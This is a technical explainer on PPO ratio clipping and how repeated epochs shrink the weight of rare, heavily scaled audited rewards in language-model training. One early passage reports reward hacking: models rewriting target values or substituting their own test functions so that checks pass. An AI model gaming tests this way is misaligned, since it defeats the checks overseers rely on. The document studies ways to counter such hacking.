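# How PPO's ratio clipping limits the influence of rare, heavily scaled audited samples

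## Rare audits, scaled rewards and the PPO update

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which trains a model by scoring its outputs and raising the probability of those that score well. OpenAI researchers introduced it in 2017 and tested it on simulated robots and video games, and developers later used it to train language models. Its best-known component is ratio clipping. PPO takes several training steps on each batch of outputs, and clipping removes the incentive to keep changing an output's probability once it has moved by a set proportion, often 20%. This keeps a single batch from changing the model too much.

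Clipping becomes a problem when only a few outputs get a trustworthy score. An expert review or a full test suite may cost too much to run on every output, so a developer can check a random few and scale up their rewards to make up for the unchecked ones. On average, the scaled rewards equal those from checking everything. But training on them may not have the same effect, because PPO's clip depends on how far an output's probability has moved, regardless of the size of its reward.

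### Spot-checking as a training signal

Reinforcement learning treats a language model as a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible output for a given prompt. Training samples outputs from the policy, gives each a reward, and shifts probability toward the outputs with higher rewards. Automatic checks can supply a reward for every output, but models learn to pass them without doing the task. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) studies two environments where this happens. In a number puzzle, the model rewrites the target value in its own solution file so that the supplied test passes. In a set of programming problems, it writes its own version of the test function, which the grader then runs.

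Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that more data from the same faulty checker does not help. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks.) They compare two situations where the checker accepts the same outputs, but different ones among them are truly correct. Training produces the same record of prompts, outputs and scores in both, so nobody can tell from it which situation applies, and an update that reduces wrong answers in one can increase them in the other. In one of their experiments, a small language model had to replace the digits of a sequence, but the checker looked only at the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct.

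An audit is a check by the expensive, trusted judge. Let q, the audit rate, be the probability that the judge checks a given output, with a fresh random draw for each one. If training simply added a fine whenever an audit found a violation, rare audits would mean a weak signal: at a rate of 1%, a fine of 1 costs the average violation only 0.01. Inverse-probability scaling removes this dilution by dividing each audited reward by q. Write R for the reward the judge would give, and let an unaudited output receive 0. Then, averaging over the random draw,

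E[scaled reward] = q × (R/q) + (1 − q) × 0

= R.

That is the reward under full checking, where the judge sees every output and no scaling is needed. Li and colleagues use a version of this scaling for the case where a simple check has already given a reward a. An output caught cheating in an audit gets a + (c − a)/q, where c is the reward it would receive under full checking, so the average is again c. In their number puzzle, a = 1.2, c = −0.8 and the audit rate q is 28%, so an output caught cheating receives about −5.94.

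The proof requires only that every output that matters has some chance of an audit and that the judge is right. Moya and colleagues note that their version does not cover outputs with zero audit probability or systematic errors in the judge's labels. The audit rate need not be high, since in theory a rate of one in a million gives the same average as one in two.

A closely related result in economics comes from Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime and punishment, which predicts equal deterrence whenever the probability of a fine multiplied by its size stays constant. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language-model training. Each output is audited with some probability, and it is fined if the audit finds that its easily computed score was too generous by more than a set tolerance. Wang and colleagues vary the probability and the fine together,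 keeping their product constant. Their experiments, which use a training method without PPO's clip, do not bear out Becker's prediction.

### Why one plain gradient step survives the scaling

To illustrate how the scaling affects training, suppose a model violates a rule in 10% of its outputs. If every output were audited, a violation would get a reward of −1 and a compliant output would get 0. Only 1% of outputs are audited, so the penalty is multiplied by 100, and a violation caught by an audit gets a reward of −100. For simplicity, each output counts as a single action with a single probability.

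Training methods in this family first subtract a baseline from the reward. The baseline is an estimate of the policy's average reward, and the remainder is the advantage A, which measures how much better or worse this output did than expected. This makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. Here the natural baseline is −0.1, because the reward has a 10% chance of being −1 and a 90% chance of being 0.

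| Output | Chance, given the output | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violation, full checking | 1 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Compliant, full checking | 1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Violation, audit misses it (q = 1%) | 0.99 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Violation, audit catches it (q = 1%) | 0.01 | −100 | −99.9 |
| Compliant, audited or not (q = 1%) | 1 | 0 | +0.1 |

The average advantage of a violation under audits is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × (−99.9) = 0.099 − 0.999 = −0.9, the same as under full checking. But in 99 cases out of 100 a violation gets the same advantage as a compliant output, 0.1, and in the remaining case it gets a penalty 111 times as large as under full checking.

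The plain policy gradient, the simplest training rule, turns out not to care. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write it as

g = average over samples of A × ∇ log π(output),

where π(output) is the probability the policy gives to the output and ∇ log π(output) is the direction in which to change the model's parameters so as to raise that probability fastest. The advantage enters only as a multiplier. Once the policy has written its outputs, the directions do not depend on the audits at all; the audit draw affects only the advantages. So the average of g over all possible draws equals g with each advantage replaced by its average, and those averages are the full-checking advantages. Li and colleagues prove this in the form that matters for their own setting, where the baseline is the mean reward of several outputs written for the same prompt.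 That baseline itself shifts when an audit catches one of the outputs, but it is linear in the rewards too, so the argument still goes through.

A policy with one adjustable number makes this concrete. Let θ be the log-odds of a violation (the logarithm of the probability of violating divided by the probability of complying). At a violation rate of 10%, ∇ log π is 0.9 for a violation and −0.1 for a compliant output. Under full checking, the average gradient per output is

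0.1 × (−0.9) × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 × (−0.1) = −0.081 − 0.009 = −0.09,

which lowers θ and makes violations rarer. Now take a batch of 1,000 outputs with exactly 100 violations, of which an audit catches one. The 99 missed violations contribute 99 × 0.1 × 0.9 = +8.91 to the sum. The 900 compliant outputs contribute 900 × 0.1 × (−0.1) = −9. The caught violation contributes −99.9 × 0.9 = −89.91. The total is −90, or −0.09 per output, exactly as before.

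A single caught violation supplies −89.91 of the −90 total, while the contributions of the missed violations and the compliant outputs almost cancel. If the audits had caught nothing, the sum would have been zero. At low audit rates, an unbiased estimate gets nearly all its information about the rule from the rare violations that audits catch.

Scaling the rewards adds noise. For a violation, the standard deviation of the scaled reward across audit draws is √((1 − q)/q), which is 9.95 at an audit rate of 1%, against a mean of −1. Each output has a 0.1% chance of being both a violation and audited, so about 37% of batches of 1,000 outputs contain no caught violation. Moya and colleagues warn alongside their proof that small audit probabilities produce large weights and can make the estimate more variable. This noise averages out over many small steps, as long as the large, rare pushes are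 applied at full size.

### One iteration of PPO

The plain policy gradient uses each batch for one gradient step, which is wasteful when generating the outputs takes most of the compute. Schulman and colleagues designed PPO to take several gradient steps on the same batch.

1. The current policy writes a batch of outputs. The training program stores the probability that the policy gave to each one.
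2. Each output gets its reward. Under spot-checking, the audit draw happens here, and the judge scores the outputs it selects.
3. The program subtracts the baseline to get the advantages. In PPO the baseline usually comes from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward.
4. The program goes over the batch for several epochs, an epoch being one full pass. In each epoch it splits the batch into minibatches, and for each minibatch it recomputes the probability of every output under the policy as it now stands, then takes a gradient step.
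5. The updated policy takes the place of the old one, and the next iteration starts with fresh outputs.

The advantages from step 3 stay fixed throughout step 4, so an audit draw affects every epoch. The one caught violation keeps its advantage of −99.9 on each pass, and the missed violations keep theirs of +0.1.

The number of passes (epochs) varies. Schulman and colleagues used 3 on Atari games, 10 on a set of simulated robotics tasks and 15 on a harder group of humanoid tasks. In the robotics tasks, splitting 2,048 timesteps into minibatches of 64 gives 32 gradient steps per epoch, so 10 epochs make 320 steps on the same data, assuming a single simulated robot collects it. For language models, Lambert gives 2 to 6 epochs as a typical range in *Lecture 4* of his course on reinforcement learning from human feedback.

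After the first gradient step, the policy being trained differs slightly from the one that generated the batch. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio r, which is an output's probability under the policy being updated divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. At the start of step 4, r = 1 for every output. If an output becomes half as likely, r = 0.5. The natural objective is the average of r × A, which increases when the policy makes good outputs more likely and bad ones less likely.

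Left alone, this objective pushes too hard. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues scored each variant on a scale where 0 was a random policy and 1 the best result. Training on r × A without any restraint scored −0.39, worse than random, because one of the tasks went badly wrong. Their remedy is the clipped surrogate:

L = average over samples of min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ).

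The term clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) equals r when r is between the two bounds, and the nearer bound otherwise. "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared several settings, and ε = 0.2, which puts the bounds at 0.8 and 1.2, did best with a score of 0.82. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms makes the objective pessimistic. It ignores changes in r beyond the bounds that would improve the objective, but counts in full those that would make it worse.

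### Where the linearity goes

The clip has no effect on the first gradient step. Every ratio is 1, well inside the bounds, and the gradient of r × A at r = 1 is A × ∇ log π, the plain policy gradient. Schulman and colleagues point out that the clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order there. Lambert notes that with one epoch and no minibatches, PPO reduces to the plain policy gradient, because the ratios stay at 1 and the clip never activates. This setup preserves the average that inverse-probability scaling is meant to give. Splitting the batch into minibatches is enough to change this, because the first minibatch updates the policy before the second is processed.

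From the second step on, r depends on the audits. If the first step included the caught violation, with its advantage of −99.9, the policy has moved sharply away from that output and its ratio has dropped. If the audits missed it, the ratio has hardly changed or has risen slightly. The gradient of r × A is then the product of A and the gradient of r, which both depend on the same random audits, so its average generally differs from the product of their averages. Even without a clip, therefore, several steps on one batch do not exactly reproduce full checking. The discrepancy is small for small steps, because the ratios stay close to 1.

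The clip imposes a stricter limit, because with ε = 0.2 the caught violation contributes no gradient once its ratio falls below 0.8, whether the penalty is 100 or 1. Its term in the objective starts at −99.9, rises to −79.92 as the ratio falls to 0.8, and stays there if the ratio falls further. Under full checking, the same violation's term rises from −0.9 to −0.72 and goes flat at the same ratio. Dividing the reward by q makes the term 111 times larger but doesn't change where it goes flat.

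Under full checking, all 100 violations in the batch would push the policy in the same direction, each until its ratio reached the clipping bound. With 1% audits, only one does, and the other 99 have small advantages of the wrong sign. Whether this matters depends on how quickly the caught output reaches its bound and how many gradient steps remain after that.

Other parts of a real training run are also nonlinear in the reward. For example, advantage normalization rescales the advantages to a standard spread, gradient-norm clipping (which is separate from the ratio clip) caps the length of the whole update, adaptive optimizers such as Adam adjust each parameter's step to the size of its recent gradients, and some critics learn from the scaled rewards. The calculations in the following sections hold all of these fixed and compare PPO with and without the ratio clip.

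## What the clip does to one sample's gradient

For each sample, the clipped surrogate takes the smaller of rA and clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A. Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, proves that this equals a simpler expression:

min( rA, A + ε|A| ),

where |A| is the size of the advantage regardless of its sign. Multiplying A into the clip gives rA held between a floor of A − ε|A| and a ceiling of A + ε|A|. The floor then drops out, because whenever rA falls below it, rA is the smaller of the two terms and the minimum selects it. What remains is rA with a ceiling.

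Every sample starts at r = 1, where its term equals A, which is ε|A| below the term's maximum. With ε = 0.2, the term for a sample with A = +1 rises from 1 to 1.2 as r rises to 1.2, and the term for a sample with A = −1 rises from −1 to −0.8 as r falls to 0.8. Past those points the term is constant, so its gradient is zero.

### Six cases

The old policy's probability is a fixed number, so ∇r = r ∇ log π, and below the ceiling a sample contributes rA ∇ log π to the gradient. At the ceiling, the sample's term is constant, so it contributes nothing.

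| | r below 1 − ε | r inside the range | r above 1 + ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A > 0 | rA ∇ log π (wrong-way) | rA ∇ log π | 0 (switched off) |
| A < 0 | 0 (switched off) | rA ∇ log π | rA ∇ log π (wrong-way) |

*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) derives the same cases. The clip switches off a sample's gradient once the sample has moved past the bound in the direction its advantage favours, meaning a good output has become over 20% more likely or a bad one over 20% less likely. A wrong-way sample, which has moved out of the range against its advantage, keeps its gradient.

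The wrong-way entries depend on the minimum in PPO's formula. If the objective used only the clipped term, it would be flat on both sides of the clip range, and a good output that had accidentally become much less likely would have no gradient to bring it back. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) reports that PPO trained without the minimum failed on all the simulated robotics tasks tested. For a bad output that has become more likely, the objective also has no lower bound, which matters when penalties are very large.

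### What has a cap and what does not

The ceiling limits the objective's gain from one sample to ε|A|, which grows with the size of the advantage. For the violation in the earlier example, this limit is 0.18 under full checking (A = −0.9) and 19.98 when a 1% audit catches it (A = −99.9).

For both, the term stops increasing at a ratio of 0.8, so the advantage determines how steeply a sample's term rises, and ε determines the ratio at which it stops rising.

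The bound on r is also relative to the output's original probability. *BandPO* (2026), a proposal to replace fixed bounds in language-model training, points out that the room for movement therefore shrinks in proportion to that probability. With ε = 0.2, a good output with a probability of 10% loses its gradient after gaining 2 percentage points, while one with a probability of 0.1% loses it after gaining only 0.02 points.

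However, the gradient at r = 1 is still the plain, uncapped policy gradient, so the first step includes the full 111-fold difference between the two violations.

### One step with a light sample and a heavy one

The one-parameter policy from the previous section shows what this does to the ratio. Its parameter θ is the log-odds of a violation, the starting violation rate is 10%, and ∇ log π for a violation is 0.9. Suppose one gradient step adds 0.01 times the sample's gradient to θ, ignoring the other samples for now.

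| | A = −0.9 (full checking) | A = −99.9 (caught by a 1% audit) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient at r = 1 | −0.81 | −89.91 |
| Change in θ | −0.0081 | −0.8991 |
| Violation rate after the step | 9.93% | 4.33% |
| Ratio after the step | 0.993 | 0.433 |
| Position | inside the range | far past the bound of 0.8 |

The light sample would need about 34 steps of this size to reach the bound by itself. The heavy sample passes the bound in one step and ends at 0.43.

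The objective rises by 19.98 for the heavy sample. Without the ceiling it would have risen by 0.567 × 99.9, or about 56.7. The 36.7 difference did not affect where the policy ended up, because the optimizer computed the step from the slope at r = 1, where the ceiling did not yet apply. On the next step the gradient is zero, so the sample neither pushes the ratio lower nor pulls it back toward 0.8.

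The ratio crosses the bound when θ falls by 0.245. At this step size, any violation with an advantage below about −27 moves the ratio past the bound in its first step. With the same baseline of −0.1, these are the violations caught at audit rates below about 3.7%. This threshold depends on the step size. With a step ten times smaller, the heavy sample's ratio would be about 0.92, still inside the clipping range, so the sample would continue to contribute to the gradient.

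At the larger step size, a heavy sample moves the policy much further than ε = 0.2 suggests, but other parts of the training program can shrink that first step. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) lists nine additions in OpenAI's standard PPO code that the original paper describes barely or not at all. One limits each reward to a preset range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10. Applied directly to an audited reward of −100, the wider range would cut it to −10 before PPO computed any ratio. Another limits the length of the whole gradient to 0.5, which shrinks every sample's contribution to that step by the same factor. If a heavy sample moves the policy only slightly, the cause may be one of these limits rather than the ratio clip.

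### Do ratios stay inside the range?

The clip limits the influence of the heavy sample above from the second step on, but not on the first. The first step is therefore an exception to how textbooks often describe the clip. For example, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that it prevents extreme updates by "limiting how strongly any single sample can influence learning".

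Engstrom and colleagues likewise argue that, for a whole batch, the size of the first step depends on how steep the unclipped objective is, so the policy can end up arbitrarily far away. They therefore expect the optimizer's settings, such as the learning rate, to determine how far PPO moves the policy, and suggest this as one reason PPO is so sensitive to those settings.

They then trained agents on Humanoid, a simulated walking task, and recorded the largest ratio among the sampled actions every 25 steps. This maximum consistently exceeded 1 + ε, both in standard PPO and in a stripped-down version with the clip but without the extra code.

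They also recorded the average KL divergence between successive policies, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. An older method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), keeps this divergence below a fixed limit. For both PPO versions the average stayed small, judged against TRPO's limit of 0.07. The two measurements are compatible because an average over thousands of actions can stay low while a few individual ratios go far outside the range. An output caught by a rare audit is likely to have one of those extreme ratios.

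Wang, He and colleagues trained PPO with ε = 0.2 on six robotics tasks, with ten random seeds each, and compared the policy before and after each full PPO iteration. On three of the tasks, Hopper, Reacher and Walker2d, more than 30% of the ratios ended outside the clipping range. The largest ratios were above 4 on almost all tasks, although the clipping range's upper bound was 1.2.

Overshoot is one way for a ratio to get there. Wang, He and colleagues identified another, in which the remaining samples move a switched-off sample's ratio further out. All samples share the same network, so a step that one sample causes changes the probabilities of the others. Their theorem gives the condition. Let ∇L be the gradient of the whole batch's objective and ∇r the gradient of the switched-off sample's ratio. If

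⟨∇L, ∇r⟩ × A > 0,

meaning that the batch is pushing the ratio in the direction the sample's advantage favours, then any small enough step along ∇L takes the ratio further from 1. In statistics over a million samples, the condition held for 25% to 45% of them, depending on the task. Momentum can add to the effect, because an optimizer that keeps part of its earlier updates continues in their direction after the gradient has gone.

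Consider the one-parameter policy under full checking, with 100 violations at A = −0.9 and 900 compliant outputs at A = +0.1. When the violation rate falls to 8%, the violations' ratio reaches r = 0.8 and the clip sets their gradient to zero. Just before that, the batch's summed gradient is −73.6, with −66.24 from the violations and −7.36 from the compliant outputs. Just after, only the compliant outputs' −7.36 remains. It still lowers θ, so the violations' ratio continues to fall below 0.8, at about a tenth of the previous speed.

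The clip never zeroes the gradient of the compliant outputs in this example. Their probability starts at 90% and cannot exceed 100%, so their ratio cannot exceed 1.11. In general, with ε = 0.2, no output whose probability starts above about 83% can reach the upper bound of 1.2.

### What the clip still does

Ratios leave the range even with the clip, but they would usually leave it by more without it. When Wang, He and colleagues trained PPO with ε = 0.6 and with no clip, the largest ratios became much larger in both cases, and performance collapsed on all the tasks. They took this as partly contradicting *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study by much of the same team as *Implementation Matters*. By their account, *A Closer Look* had already found ratios outside the range and attributed PPO's performance to its auxiliary code, not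 to the clip.

Engstrom and colleagues later got the opposite result when they removed the clip. They searched over learning rates and combinations of the extra code, and their best version without clipping performed nearly as well as standard PPO.

| Average reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with clip and extra code | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO with clip only | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
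| PPO without clip, extra code tuned | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |

Their chosen settings suggest a reason for the disagreement. The search selected a policy learning rate 5 to 7.5 times lower for the version without clipping than for standard PPO. Smaller steps can apparently provide much of the clip's benefit, at least on these tasks, whereas removing the clip without lowering the learning rate leaves steps that are too large.

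Lowering the learning rate and clipping the ratio affect audited samples differently. Under plain gradient steps, a lower learning rate shrinks every sample's gradient by the same factor, so a violation caught at a 1% audit rate still has 111 times the gradient of one caught when every sample is checked. Clipping stops the gradient from either violation at the same probability ratio.

Researchers continued to disagree after 2020 about whether the clip bounds the ratios. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) lists studies on both sides, with the original PPO paper among those that interpret clipping as a bound. It also notes that the KL divergence can be large even when the sampled ratios stay in range. Wang, He and colleagues prove that this can happen because a sampled action's ratio does not limit how the probabilities of unsampled actions change. If the new policy's probability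 for one of those actions approaches zero, the KL divergence grows without limit.

*Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) agrees that clipping does not prevent large deviations, and locates the problem in the missing corrective gradient: once a sample is switched off, it cannot help the policy recover. Its proposed objective for one sample is

rA − (|A| / 2ε) × (r − 1)².

The slope of this in r is A − |A|(r − 1)/ε, which is zero at r = 1 + ε for a good output and at r = 1 − ε for a bad one. The best ratio is therefore PPO's bound, but the slope reverses past it. The heavy sample at r = 0.433 would get a slope about 1.8 times as large as its original one, in the opposite direction. Wang, He and colleagues had earlier tried a milder version that reverses the slope outside the range at a fraction of its original strength, and far fewer ratios ended up outside the range.

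Both changes fix the overshoot but don't restore the scaling. The samples with A = −99.9 and A = −0.9 still both settle at a ratio of 0.8. Enforcing the bound more strictly would bring a heavy sample's influence even closer to that of an ordinary one.

Liu's note confirms the weaker reading of the clip. For a fixed negative advantage, every ratio at or below 1 − ε gives the same maximum, so with ε = 0.2 the objective is the same at 0.8 as at 0.1. Liu expects ratios to stay moderate in practice, partly because training starts at r = 1 and partly because updates from good and bad outputs interact through the shared network, which Liu thinks favours smaller deviations. In Wang, He and colleagues' measurements, this sharing had the opposite effect on a quarter to nearly half of the samples. Which effect dominates depends on how the gradients in the batch line up, and neither argument gives a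 general rule.

Recent theory mostly does not answer this question directly. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence bounds for PPO by assuming, among other things, separate limits on the size of any advantage and on how far the policy moves in KL divergence. It does not derive either limit from the clip. The bound contains an error floor that further training does not remove, with one term each for batch reuse, policy drift and clipping. All three terms grow with the square of the largest advantage, so raising the advantage limit from 0.9 to 99.9, with everything else fixed, multiplies the floor by about 12,300. The floor is a conservative upper bound, not a forecast of actual error, but it shows that in this analysis the clip does not make large advantages harmless.

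*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives a more favourable result for a simplified PPO for language models. The clip there yields guarantees on how many samples training needs, without requiring the ratios to stay bounded throughout. The analysis assumes that an unspecified optimizer finds a policy close to the best one for the clipped objective, so it does not cover a single large step that moves a ratio past the clip bound.

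### The clip as a brake that matches the push

Alongside the clip, Schulman and colleagues proposed a second version of PPO that subtracts a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the old policy, with the same β for the whole batch. Colletti and Holzinger show that the clip has exactly the same gradient as a KL penalty whose strength differs from sample to sample, though researchers have usually treated the two versions as rivals.

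The derivation is short. For one sampled output, the estimate of the KL divergence is −log r, so up to a constant the penalty adds β log π to the objective. The sample's term becomes rA + β log π. Treat β as a fixed number while differentiating, and the gradient is

(rA + β) ∇ log π.

With β = 0 this is the ordinary, unclipped gradient. With β = −rA it is zero. The clip therefore corresponds to

- β = −rA on switched-off samples,
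- β = 0 on all others.

This gives the same cases as the table above. The equality holds at every step of training, except when a ratio is exactly on a bound. Schulman and colleagues' earlier observation covered only values of r near 1.

Strictly, the extra term is a KL penalty only for bad outputs. For a bad output, A is negative and β is positive, so the term resists the fall in the output's probability. For a good output, β is negative, which a true KL penalty's coefficient never is, and the term resists further increases in the probability.

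The size of β is r|A|, so it grows with the size of the advantage. Just past the bound of 0.8, it is about 0.72 for the violation under full checking and about 79.9 for the one caught by a 1% audit. Once the ratio has crossed the bound, the clip cancels the sample's gradient exactly, however large that gradient is. Dividing a reward by q enlarges both the gradient and the term that cancels it, so the scaling has no effect beyond the bound.

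An ordinary KL penalty behaves differently because its β does not depend on the advantage. In Liu's solution for PPO with both a clip and a KL penalty, the penalty alone would set the best ratio at exp((A − λ)/β), where A is the output's average advantage and λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A larger advantage would then always give a larger ratio. The clip limits the ratio, usually to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

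Colletti and Holzinger tested their identity on five simulated robotics tasks, training each variant for a million steps with five random seeds. They compared the clip with their per-sample penalty and with the two single-coefficient penalties from the original PPO paper, one fixed and one that adapts between iterations.

| Final return | Clip | Per-sample penalty | Fixed β | Adaptive β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
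| Ant | 2193 | 2193 | 16 | 159 |
| HalfCheetah | 1955 | 1955 | 2111 | 2207 |
| Hopper | 2598 | 2598 | 2616 | 2236 |
| Humanoid | 660 | 660 | 342 | 553 |
| Walker2d | 3717 | 3717 | 3995 | 3639 |

The first two columns match exactly, including their spreads across seeds, as they did on two smaller tasks. Since the theorem guarantees equal gradients, this mainly confirms that the code implements the formula. The single-coefficient penalties in the other columns do about as well as the clip on three tasks and much worse on Ant and Humanoid, the two with the most complex bodies to control. Colletti and Holzinger's explanation is that a β strong enough to hold back a few runaway samples also holds back all the well-behaved ones.

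When audits are rare, the runaway samples are also the informative ones. In the earlier batch of 1,000 outputs, the single caught violation supplied −89.91 of a total gradient of −90. A single β strong enough to stop that sample would suppress nearly all the information from the audit, while a weaker one would let the sample move the policy in proportion to its weight, along with any noise from catching only one violation. The robotics tasks contain no such samples, so the clip's advantage on Ant and Humanoid may not carry over to training with audits.

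## How repeated epochs shrink an audited sample's weight

The clip acts only after the first step, so its effect on an audited sample depends on how many passes PPO makes over the batch. A heavily scaled sample may contribute only on the first pass, while one with a small advantage usually contributes on every pass, so more passes undo more of the scaling.

### One parameter per sample

A gradient step with learning rate η changes a sample's log-probability by about η × A × |∇ log π|² through the sample's own gradient. The gradients of the other samples in the step also change it. The simplest model ignores the other samples, as if each sample had a parameter to itself. It also omits the factor r that multiplies the gradient once the policy has moved. Both omissions matter, so the calculations below include both effects.

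In this model, every step lowers the logarithm of a penalized sample's ratio by the same amount, which is s under full checking. Dividing the reward by q makes the advantage about 1/q times as large, so an audited sample's log-ratio falls by s/q per step. Let K be the number of steps that use the sample. If PPO splits the batch into minibatches, it uses each sample once per epoch, so K is the number of epochs.

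The penalty stays active until the log-ratio reaches ln(1 − ε), which is −0.223 for ε = 0.2. Just before step j, the log-ratio is −(j − 1)s/q, so step j has an effect only if (j − 1)s/q is less than 0.223. The number of active steps is therefore

n = min( K, ⌈0.223 q/s⌉ ),

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. Without the clip, the sample would move by K × s/q in total, and with it the sample moves by n × s/q. The retained share, the part of the unclipped push that remains after clipping, is n/K.

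The first step always happens, so the retained share is at least 1/K, and with K = 1 the clip removes nothing. Suppose K = 4 and s = 0.005. Under full checking, a penalized output then becomes about 2% less likely over the whole batch.

| Audit rate | Log-ratio change per step | Active steps | Retained share | Final ratio with clip | Final ratio without clip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
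| 100% (full checking) | −0.005 | 4 | 100% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10% | −0.05 | 4 | 100% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 5% | −0.1 | 3 | 75% | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1% | −0.5 | 1 | 25% | 0.61 | 0.14 |

The retained share also measures how far the average movement over audit draws falls short of that under full checking. Each output is audited with probability q and moves by n × s/q if audited, so its average movement is n × s. Under full checking, it moves by K × s, as long as it stays inside the clip range. At an audit rate of 1%, four epochs with auditing therefore move the policy as far, on average, as one epoch of full checking.

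*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) describes the same loss in language-model training, without audits, and calls it "delayed convergence of negative samples".

### The same push in smaller steps

A developer who adds epochs usually lowers the learning rate as well. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, give a reason for this. They treat each PPO iteration as one correct policy-gradient step followed by K − 1 steps whose error grows with the distance from the policy that generated the data. For exact gradients and C iterations, they prove that the smallest squared gradient reached in training is at most

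2Δ/(ηCK) + η²(K − 1)(2K − 1)R²G²/6,

where Δ is the initial distance from the best achievable return, and R and G are constants of the problem. The first term falls as K rises, because extra steps on old data cost no new samples. The second is the price of those steps, and it is zero at K = 1. For larger K, the best learning rate in their bound shrinks in proportion to 1/K, which keeps the total push K × η constant.

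In the model above, this means replacing 4 steps of 0.005 with 40 steps of 0.0005. The total is still 0.02, so nothing changes under full checking, but audited samples lose more of their weight.

| Audit rate | Retained share, K = 4, s = 0.005 | Retained share, K = 40, s = 0.0005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 75% | 57.5% |
| 1% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.1% | 25% | 2.5% |

With smaller steps, the log-ratio stops closer to the clipping bound. At an audit rate of 1%, a coarse first step takes it to −0.5, more than twice as far as the bound, while five fine steps stop at −0.25. Much of the audited sample's remaining weight in the coarse case therefore comes from overshooting the bound. The 25% that remains at an audit rate of 0.1% is an extreme case, because the single step would make the output about 150 times less likely. The limits on rewards and gradient length in standard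 PPO code would probably prevent a step that large.

In the limit of very small steps, every audited sample stops at −0.223 whatever its weight. The average movement over audit draws is then 0.223 × q, so halving the audit rate q halves the effect. Dividing the reward by q was meant to remove this dilution. The scaling still helps, but only partly. Dividing by an audit rate of 1% multiplies the reward by 100, but over 40 fine steps it multiplies the sample's total movement by only 12.5. At 0.1%, the reward grows 1,000-fold and the movement 25-fold.

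Rearranging the formula gives the audit rate above which the clip never binds:

q > (K − 1)s / 0.223.

For K = 4 and s = 0.005, the threshold audit rate is 6.7%. Keeping the full weight at an audit rate of 1% would require s below about 0.00074, nearly seven times smaller. The policy would then need about seven times as many batches to move the same distance, although each batch would supply fresh audits.

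Changing the clip range ε is another option, but it has a weaker effect. With 40 fine steps at an audit rate of 1%, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the number of active steps from 3 to 8 and the retained share from 7.5% to 20%.

### One step per batch

In *A2C is a special case of PPO*, Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues (2022) confirmed in code that PPO with a single step per batch reduces to the plain policy gradient. They compared it with A2C (advantage actor-critic), a standard algorithm that takes one plain policy-gradient step per batch. They trained both for 3,000 steps on CartPole, a small task in which the policy balances a pole on a moving cart. With matched settings and random seeds, the two trained models agreed to every printed digit.

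Making PPO match A2C took more than setting the number of epochs to 1. It also required using the whole batch as a single minibatch, turning off advantage normalization and the clip on the critic's loss, and giving PPO the same optimizer and learning rate as A2C. A developer who wants the unbiased average from inverse-probability scaling needs three of these settings for the policy update: one epoch, one minibatch and no advantage normalization.

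A single step keeps an audited sample's full weight but does not make the result safe. If PPO took the whole push of 0.02 in one step, the log-ratio of an output caught at an audit rate of 1% would fall by 2, giving a ratio of 0.14. The step is unbiased to first order, but a change that large is well outside the range where a first-order approximation describes the new policy well.

A developer would not want to take the K unclipped steps that the retained share is measured against. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports experiments using several epochs per batch with A2C and with REINFORCE, the original form of the plain policy gradient. In those experiments, five epochs made the KL divergence grow out of control and performance collapse, and two epochs led to the same collapse after a longer time. Full checking is the better comparison because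 a fully checked sample in the model above takes its K steps without coming near the bound.

*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* proposes dropping the clip and ending the epochs early for the whole batch, so that each sample gets the same number of steps. After each epoch, the algorithm averages |r − 1| over the samples and stops if the average exceeds a threshold. It beat PPO on many simulated control tasks. Under rare audits, a rule like this would keep the heavy sample active for as long as the light ones. But a batch average is poor at detecting one extreme sample, because in a batch of 1,000 outputs, a caught violation at a ratio of 0.14 adds less than 0.001 to the average.

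### Putting the factor r back

Below the ceiling, a sample's gradient is rA ∇ log π. For a penalized output, r falls with every step, so each step is smaller than the last. In the model, the log-ratio now changes by (s/q) × r instead of s/q. This slows a heavy sample even without a clip, so the slowing can't all be attributed to the clip.

The table compares the average movement over audit draws with the movement under full checking, for the same settings as before.

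| Steps and audit rate | Model without r, with clip | With r, with clip | With r, without clip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K = 4, q = 10% | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| K = 4, q = 5% | 75% | 69% | 88% |
| K = 4, q = 1% | 25% | 25% | 61% |
| K = 40, q = 1% | 12.5% | 11.5% | 56% |
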